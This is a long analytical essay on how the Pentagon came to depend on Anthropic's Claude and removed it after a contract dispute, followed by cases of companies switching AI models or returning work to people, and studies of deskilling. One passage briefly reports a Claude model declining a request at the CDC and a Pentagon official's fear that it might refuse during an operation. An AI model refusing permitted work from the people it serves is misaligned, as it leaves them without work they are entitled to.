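US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Late that year, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports. Palantir, a defense software company, hosted Claude on the classified networks. From March 2025, military users had Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic offered only to national security customers.

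A Pentagon security agency then gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the government authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. In July, the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the department's operations. Throughout this period, the Pentagon's suppliers accepted a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

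By February 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were all available on unclassified military systems, but only Claude was available on classified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a podcast that this was partly because the competitors had pursued large customers less aggressively than Anthropic, which sent its own engineers to work with those customers (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

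### The dispute over two limits

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for everyday unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that kill on their own, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

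The Pentagon held that the law should limit what the military does, and that a private supplier should not add limits of its own. Officials told Axios that they could not argue with a company over individual uses, before or after the fact. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception. A commander could hardly rely on such a call in the middle of an operation.

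The Pentagon could have refused to buy Claude on Anthropic's conditions, but it would have lost its only model for classified work. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from, which was true only for its unclassified systems. He gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The judge in California later observed that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is better evidence of how much the Pentagon needed Claude.

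Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation a little over an hour later and made it formal on March 3. On March 5, the department's chief information officer told all its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

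In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down the designation under one law. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

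### When the Pentagon's leaders noticed

Michael dates the discovery to January 2026. Early that month, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela, and Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic calls this a routine question, but Michael took it as a sign that the Pentagon might lose access to Claude. He told Hegseth he was worried that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next such operation. Michael says the leadership then had a "whoa moment", when it realised that it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

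Michael's account needs some caution because he gave it a week after Trump's order, when it helped to justify what the department had done. The Pentagon must have known the basic fact, since its own officials had decided which models to clear. Michael had also been negotiating with Amodei since early December. But the leaders seem to have missed what the fact meant for them. They had spent months demanding that a supplier change its terms, with nothing to replace Claude if the supplier refused.

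Part of what Michael feared could not have happened as he described. Anthropic supplies a finished copy of the model, and the California district court found it undisputed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down that copy once the military is running it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, which existed only in the contract. A refusal was a more realistic worry, because a developer's training can lead a model to decline a request. This had happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

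The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic for new versions of Claude. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, citing this reliance on regular updates as one reason not to make the military keep an unwanted supplier. Without updates, Claude would have kept working, but the field moves so fast that it would soon have been worse than what other countries could get. The more likely danger was therefore a gradual decline, which would have left some time to find a replacement.

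### What staff had to remove

In March 2026, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors about the order for a story that Air Force Times carried. The largest job was replacing Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven contained many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of its software.

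A new model can break an old workflow even if it does the same task correctly. For example, Claude might read a hundred reports and return a plain list of place names, which another program then marks on a map. A new model might find the same places but put a sentence of explanation above the list, causing the mapping program to fail or treat the sentence as a place. Somebody then has to notice the problem, rewrite the prompt and test the whole workflow again. Each repair is small, but staff had made many workflows. Some had also made agents (programs in which the model carries out several steps by itself) to search large amounts of data, and they expected to lose these agents altogether.

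Replacements also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security and had helped the military adopt chatbots, estimated that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as Trump had allowed.

In the meantime, some staff did by hand the work they had been doing with Claude. One official said people were querying large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

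Not everyone complied quickly. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were delaying because they were still using Claude to create workflows. More work was therefore coming to depend on Claude after the order to remove it. Others expected the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline, and contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Waiting was reasonable, because if they rebuilt everything for another model and the Pentagon then made peace with Anthropic, the work would be wasted. The Pentagon had also given them some reason to hope. On March 4, a day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

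### Was it simple to swap?

In sharp contrast to the Reuters story, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." The magazine said the swap itself would take minutes.

The source's claim that Claude would be easy to replace is probably right about the model but misleading about everything attached to it. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model rather than patching the old one, and the military tests the new model before completely replacing the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers had therefore already replaced one Claude model with another and had a procedure for testing the replacement. A model from OpenAI can go through much the same steps. But the source had an interest in making the change sound easy, since Palantir stood to lose if its customers thought Maven could not run without Claude.

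Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that staff would have to detach Claude from each piece of software separately. She said software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating"; even installing Microsoft Office takes many months there. After months of working with Claude, users knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that with a new model they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss different ones. The people with the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn.

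Some civilian agencies, by comparison, stopped using Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. One company that served the Food and Drug Administration moved its contract to a rival model. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that some defence contractors were already replacing Claude within days. These agencies and firms could leave quickly because most had rival models available, and perhaps because they had built less on Claude. Even so, trade associations for government contractors told the California court that the order had thrown their members' workflows into disarray.

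### What happened when the six months ran out

In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Claude products that the military was using in its operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By April 8 the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun to remove Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

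The 180 days in the March memo ended on September 1. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish removing Anthropic's products by that date, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a leaked memo. TechNews says this was earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, so the Pentagon had apparently extended it by then.

On September 10, two weeks after the six months in Trump's order had passed, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Claude. He said that Maven and the rest of Palantir's work had moved "months ago" and that the remainder would follow by the end of September. Vincent (2026) reports these remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the Pentagon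 had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can download and run on its own machines. Application developers choose among these models.

Both men had reasons to report success. Michael had led the negotiations that failed, and Sankar told the same interviewer that the freedom to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Michael did not say whether his 90 per cent referred to systems, users or tasks. Sankar's claim of "no operational impact" is also hard to reconcile with staff going back to Excel in March, unless he meant only that no mission had suffered. Neither man gave a cost. Still, their accounts agree on the main point, and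 nobody has reported a classified system still waiting for a replacement in November.

If Michael is right about Maven, Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months was much too long for the most important system. Officials may have shortened the approval process because the order came from the president. Or they may have treated the new model as a component of Maven, which was already approved, so nobody had to certify a new system. A shortened process would be more worrying, because hurried testing could miss faults that show up only in use. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct, and the Pentagon has not published error rates for Claude or its successors.

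It is also unclear whether the new models were better. In March, a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best available and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September, Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both could be true, since the companies had released new versions in between. One official said in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official's main complaint was that GenAI.mil did not allow agents or access to an email inbox, which would have been as frustrating with any model.

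The separation was only partial. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the designation under one of the two laws would not stop contractors from using Claude as a tool to write software for military systems. The Pentagon could still forbid this separately.

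A final court victory for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back to the Pentagon. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case. But the California court, which sided with Anthropic, also said that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier. Staff have now rebuilt their prompts and workflows for other models, so returning to Claude would mean doing some of that work a third time.

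### One cleared supplier, or use that fed on itself

The Pentagon had lost the ability to stop using Anthropic's models immediately. It regained that ability in about seven months, but nobody has published what this cost. Several operating commitments had made leaving difficult, and a second approved model would have helped with some more than others.

| What tied the Pentagon to Claude | What leaving required | Would a second approved model have helped? |
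|---|---|---|
| Only Claude had approval for classified networks | Approving and installing a rival | Yes, almost completely |
| Prompts and workflows in Maven | Rebuilding and testing them | Partly, if Palantir had also tested them on the second model |
| Agents that staff had made | Making them again | Not much |
| Users' knowledge of Claude's mistakes | Learning another model's mistakes | Only for people who had used both |

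The last column is a judgement, but it suggests that the shock in January came mainly from what the first row describes. The Pentagon had so far cleared only one company for its classified networks. Users there could not adopt anything else, so there was no contest of the kind that Brian Arthur modelled. Nothing in the record indicates that more use of Claude made it harder to approve a rival, although satisfied users may have made approval seem less urgent.

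The speed of the change in early 2026 supports this reading. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the move against Anthropic, and xAI had joined it by March 7. Signing the contracts did not mean the systems were ready, and testing continued into June. But signing them would not have begun to remove the obstacle if it had been years of accumulated practice with Claude. The Pentagon did not get everything it had demanded. According to Scientific American, OpenAI responded to protests from the public and its own staff by adding limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted.

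The other three rows do involve self-reinforcing use. Staff who had learned to build workflows with Claude Code could build the next one faster, which is a learning effect. Each workflow also gave them another reason to keep the model it ran on, which is a complementarity effect. The clearest sign of this is that some staff kept adding workflows after the order. These effects explain why leaving was slow and unpopular. But they had had little time to build up, and Kahn describes the Pentagon's Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few controlled places, and it could not launch a weapon. The IRS, by contrast, built almost all its other systems to rely on the master file.

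"Supplier lock-in" fits this case better than "path dependence". It is a weak case of path dependence by Sydow and colleagues' strict test, because it is doubtful that the Pentagon was missing out on anything better. In March 2026 many users thought Claude was the superior product, and the Pentagon wanted better terms from Claude's rivals.

Michael has concluded that the department should never again rely on one model. In September he said that relying solely on Claude had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind the leaders. Using more than one model is sensible and deals with the first row of the table. It helps less with the other rows unless staff regularly run their workflows on a second model, because switching to a cleared model that nobody has tried with Maven's prompts would still require weeks or months of repairs. The new arrangement may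 also shift the dependence to Palantir. The Pentagon can now change the model inside Maven, but the workflows are still in Maven, and Palantir's contracts for it with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion.

### Dependence on Claude and dependence on AI

Everyone in the dispute assumed that another AI model would replace Claude. Trump's order named one company, and Hegseth promised "a better and more patriotic service" in his. Neither order addressed whether the military could do the same work without any such model.

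In March 2026, the military could return to its old methods for some tasks. The people who went back to Excel lost time, but they still knew how to query a dataset, so they did not have method lock-in. Planning air strikes may be different. Sankar said that preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If those two weeks were ten working days of eight hours, the old method took 4,000 hours of work and the new one takes 4. To produce such a plan every working day by the old method, the military would need 500 planners, in ten teams of 50 that each finish on a different day.

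Sankar sells the system he was describing, and he did not say how the quality of the plans compares. But even if he exaggerates tenfold, commanders who get used to this planning speed could not maintain it without AI unless they had a large reserve of trained planners. Whether the Pentagon has kept such a reserve is not public. The order to drop Claude did not test it, because the work moved to other models.

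Some managers are making the use of AI compulsory. One official told Vincent that subordinates must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, because using AI is a skill that takes practice. That is true, but the rule also gives them less practice at working without AI. The rule does not favour any supplier, so a department with four interchangeable models could follow it and become steadily more dependent on AI while its supplier lock-in falls.

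## Companies that changed AI models or brought staff back

Like the Pentagon, many companies have replaced one AI model with another. They did this in systems already in use, and it usually took weeks or months. A few companies have announced that they would return work from AI to people, but in the two best-known cases people had never stopped doing that work.

### What it takes to change a model

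Many companies connect to AI models through a gateway, software that sits between their applications and the model providers and lets an engineer change models by editing one line. That edit is usually the smallest part of the job, according to an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, which Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports. The respondents worked on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. VentureBeat asked whether their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it, and 47 per cent said yes. Of these respondents:

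- 70 per cent said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering work, including 36 per cent who said it took over a month.
- 13 per cent said it took almost no effort.
- 55 per cent said the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45 per cent said that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model.

These percentages are approximate, because participants in VentureBeat's surveys select themselves and some of the samples are small. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports 101 respondents for the June survey in the same series, and Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, counts 162 companies that named a main platform in August. If the October survey had 160 respondents, about 75 of them had changed a model, and chance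 alone could move the 70 per cent by about ten points either way. Most changes would still have taken weeks if the true figure were 60 per cent.

The survey may also understate the difficulty, because it measured only changes that companies completed. A company that gave up after its engineers estimated six months of work would have answered no to the first question, just like a company that was happy with its model. "A few weeks" could also mean a few weeks of work for one engineer or for ten.

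VentureBeat did not ask which parts of the application needed work. Marshall's interviews suggest the first four rows of the table below, and the Pentagon's experience adds the last.

| What the company has to redo | How it came to fit the old model |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Engineers reworded them until the old model gave good answers |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the company's own examples) | The training changed only that model |
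| Tool connections | The software expects the model to request a search or a refund in a particular way |
| Tests | Engineers wrote them to catch the mistakes they had seen |
| Users' habits | Staff learned which answers to double-check |

Companies changing AI models can easily overlook their tests. If the old model sometimes invented order numbers, the engineers probably have plenty of tests for false order numbers. A new model could pass all of them and then issue the same refund twice, an error nobody had thought to test for.

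PayPal has deliberately reduced one of these costs, the work of fine-tuning models. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, told VentureBeat that the company had changed the model in an application "many times". While developing a shopping agent, PayPal moved to a smaller model and fine-tuned it, which improved its accuracy but not enough. The company later decided to fine-tune less, because the work takes a specialist team and has to start again with every new model. In effect, PayPal recognised an operating commitment while it was still small, which few of the organisations in earlier cases did.

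Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, expects the choice between leading models to matter less than the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. An earlier VentureBeat article argued that a model is easier to replace than the system that runs agents around it. In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, Messer (2026) compares this to databases. SQL, the standard language for querying them, works with any supplier's product. But companies also wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL, a language that ran only on Oracle's database, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting the rules.

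Messer has his own AI businesses to promote, and the comparison makes AI models look harder to replace than they are. Another database could not run PL/SQL at all, whereas another model can read a plain-English prompt and will often roughly follow it. A company can also have an AI model do much of the rewriting.

Whether switching models is worthwhile depends heavily on how much a company uses its model. In November 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20 per cent less than the version it replaced. Suppose a competitor's model offered a similar saving, and switching took two engineers six weeks at $5,000 a week each, or $60,000 in total. A company that spends $20,000 a month on its model would save $4,000 a month and need 15 months to recover the cost. A better model would probably come out before then. A company that spends $500,000 a month would recover the cost in under three weeks.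 The smaller company would be right to keep its current model, but its supplier can then charge it more than a competitor would.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled both for all customers late that evening. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

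This was a weak test of supplier lock-in, although it resembles a natural experiment because every customer lost the models at once, regardless of how much it had built on them. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, so most customers had had only three days to build anything that depended on it. The order covered only the two new models, and customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before, including an older Claude.

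There is also very little evidence of what customers did. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in mid-June, soon after the controls took effect. Angelopoulos of Arena, which ranks AI models, told Fortune that a restriction on an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". That is a reasonable expectation, but it doesn't show how many customers left. VentureBeat's October survey covered the relevant months but had no question about why companies had changed models.

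The survey suggests that a customer with a complicated application would have gained little by moving it to a competitor's model. More than a third of the changes took over a month, so a company that began one on June 12 might still have been working on it when Fable 5 came back. Nobody could have known this in advance, but a company that had already tested its application on a second model would not have had to guess whether switching was worthwhile.

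Besides having a second model, another possible precaution is checking users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers as well as developers to consider whether they need a way to do this. If a future order let Americans keep their access, a company that knew its users' nationality might be able to keep using a model that others had to give up.

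### How long it would take to remove Chinese models

A company that uses open-weight models is less exposed to a sudden withdrawal, because the developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. But on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

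Those figures come from telephone equipment. In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen recall that a House committee warned about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. About AI models, the chairmen write only that replacing them "can take months of work".

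The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash told the investigators it thought replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash had reason to make switching sound easy, since it was answering lawmakers who disapproved of the models. But it is plausible that many models could be replaced quickly and a few only slowly, and this broadly fits VentureBeat's results.

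Airbnb may have more to redo. It uses customised versions of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb would have to repeat that fine-tuning on any replacement, as PayPal found, though this still sounds like months of work rather than years.

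The chairmen make a stronger case that the models are hard to find. Anyone can download an open model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 27 per cent of responding enterprises could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

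Replacing AI models could take years instead of months if some are hidden in suppliers' software. If a thousand companies each need six months and all start together, they finish in six months. But if a company has to wait for its software supplier, and that supplier has to wait for another, the three replacements take a year and a half. Nobody has shown how common such chains are, so the estimate of several years is possible, but little evidence supports it.

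A company that had to leave Qwen might also pay more, or get poorer results, for years after its engineers had finished the change. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the highest American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Staying with Qwen has risks too. According to the House report, new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep the copies they already have, but without updates these would gradually fall behind, as Claude would have at the Pentagon.

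### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known example of a company that replaced staff with AI and then changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Fortune (2024) reported that conversations lasted two minutes on average, down from 11, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent. That August, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told the Financial Times that he hoped to cut its workforce to 2,000, from a peak of 5,000, according to Fortune (2024).

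By the end of the year Klarna had stopped hiring. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Siemiatkowski had also promised the remaining employees that their pay would rise faster as AI made the company more efficient. The promise gave them a personal reason to welcome more automation. It could have become self-reinforcing, since each saving from AI would help pay for raises that the company could not easily take back, but there is no evidence of how strong this effect was.

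In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that customers should always be able to speak to a person. Klarna was testing what he called "an Uber-type of setup", in which customer service agents log in and work remotely. Finextra described this as an acknowledgment that people often still want to talk to a human, although Klarna said only that it was "evolving" its strategy.

Klarna's return to human customer service was much smaller than the headlines suggested. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* explains that Klarna still used a few thousand outsourced human agents, and that Siemiatkowski hoped the new remote workers would replace them, not the chatbot. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* adds that Klarna still expected its own workforce to shrink as people left. By early 2026, the company said the chatbot was doing the work of more than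 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. AI was therefore doing more work than it had at the time of the supposed return to people.

Klarna's figures also suggest that the chatbot handled mainly simple questions. Sacra reports that the chatbot had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats. For 700 agents working 21 days, that is about 156 conversations a day each, or one every three minutes in an eight-hour shift, but conversations had previously averaged 11 minutes. Klarna may have assumed that each agent would handle three or four chats at once, or the chatbot may have received the shorter ones. The second explanation fits Siemiatkowski's later plan for AI to handle the easy questions while people provided a VIP service.

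Klarna could return to human service because thousands of people were still answering its customers fifteen months after the announcement about 700 agents. The company also planned to recruit from among those customers, who already knew its products. If it had ended its outsourcing contracts in 2024, it would have had to find and train a new workforce, though for routine payment questions this might have taken months rather than years.

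### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more quickly. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. These included 45 in customer service that it planned to replace with a voice bot on its inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot was reducing the number of calls staff had to answer.

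The staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, managers scrambling to offer overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that in August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and the 45 roles were not redundant. The bank told Information Age that its original decision was an error.

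Commonwealth Bank's reversal was easy because the employees were still there. According to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, employees could keep their current jobs, look for another role at the bank or leave. Only weeks had passed, so they hadn't had time to lose their skills or find other work. The bank apologised, and the union said the affected staff had suffered weeks of needless stress.

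The staff answering the phones knew about the problem before the bank's leaders accepted it. Their immediate managers presumably knew too, since they were offering the overtime. Unlike most people who disagree with a decision like this, the staff had a union that could take their evidence to a tribunal. Without the union, the bank might have learned of its mistake months later from customers' complaints, after the 45 workers had gone.

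The voice bot may still have worked well, handling many calls while the total number of calls grew even faster. The bank's mistake was to assume that a bot that could answer some calls would leave less work for people.

### Companies that could not go back

These cases are evidence against the strongest version of the lock-in thesis, which holds that a company that adopts AI soon can't change its supplier or its methods. Nearly half of VentureBeat's respondents said their company had changed a model within a year. Most of those changes were inconvenient, but most also ended with a model at least as good. This fits the Pentagon's experience with Claude.

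The evidence about returning work to people is much weaker. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank still had people doing the work, and much of it was answering common questions, which a new employee could learn to do fairly quickly, so neither company was in method lock-in. An insurer that had dismissed its last experienced claims handlers would face a much harder problem, because it could not hire replacements from among its customers.

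News reports are also a biased sample. Suppose ten companies regret giving a task to AI. Four still have the staff to take it back, and newspapers write about them. The other six don't, so they keep using the AI and say nothing, which makes them look like satisfied customers. A reader would see four companies try to switch back and all four succeed, when only four of the ten could do so. There is some bias in the other direction too, since a company that never boasted about its chatbot can go back to using people without anyone noticing.

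A survey could correct for both by asking companies whether they had ever wanted to return a task to people, and what happened when they tried. VentureBeat asked only about changing models. Even a good survey might not find many cases of method lock-in yet, because most companies have not delegated work to language models for long. Klarna's chatbot is less than three years old, and many people who used to do such work still work nearby or could be rehired.

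## Skill loss among people who delegate to AI

Rehiring former staff helps a company only if they can still do the work. Employees who stay but hand most of their tasks to AI may also be unable to do it. Some may lose a skill they once had, which researchers call deskilling. Others may use AI from the start and never learn the skill. The evidence so far is stronger for people failing to learn skills than for people losing them.

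### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

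Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

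The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after the doctors' exposure to AI. But they had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, as Zhou notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology. If doctors were busier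 that winter and hurried, the detection rate would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the drop was larger at centres with higher starting rates. Chance could produce that pattern, because a centre whose rate happened to be high in autumn would tend to fall back towards its usual rate in winter. But chance would not explain the overall drop unless most of the centres happened to have high rates at the same time.

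It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would have done. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous ones.

### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), suggests that deskilling did not occur. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

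| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results. When researchers measured the doctors' work without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor who had the software's markers one day might search the screen less actively the next, then recover the habit within weeks. Zhou cites an experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on. If the explanation is right, the Polish doctors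 had a temporary lapse of attention and kept their underlying skill.

Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, so having it was unlikely to erode their skill. The software did not improve their results, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors also gained practice during the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues note the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in performance without AI.

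Together, these studies make a temporary dip in skill plausible but give little support for a lasting loss among experienced doctors. They can't rule out a loss after ten years of using AI, because nobody has used it for that long yet.

### Programmers who did not learn the library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, which makes it easier to identify the cause of any difference in learning. The 52 participants programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI chat assistant that was able to write the full solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

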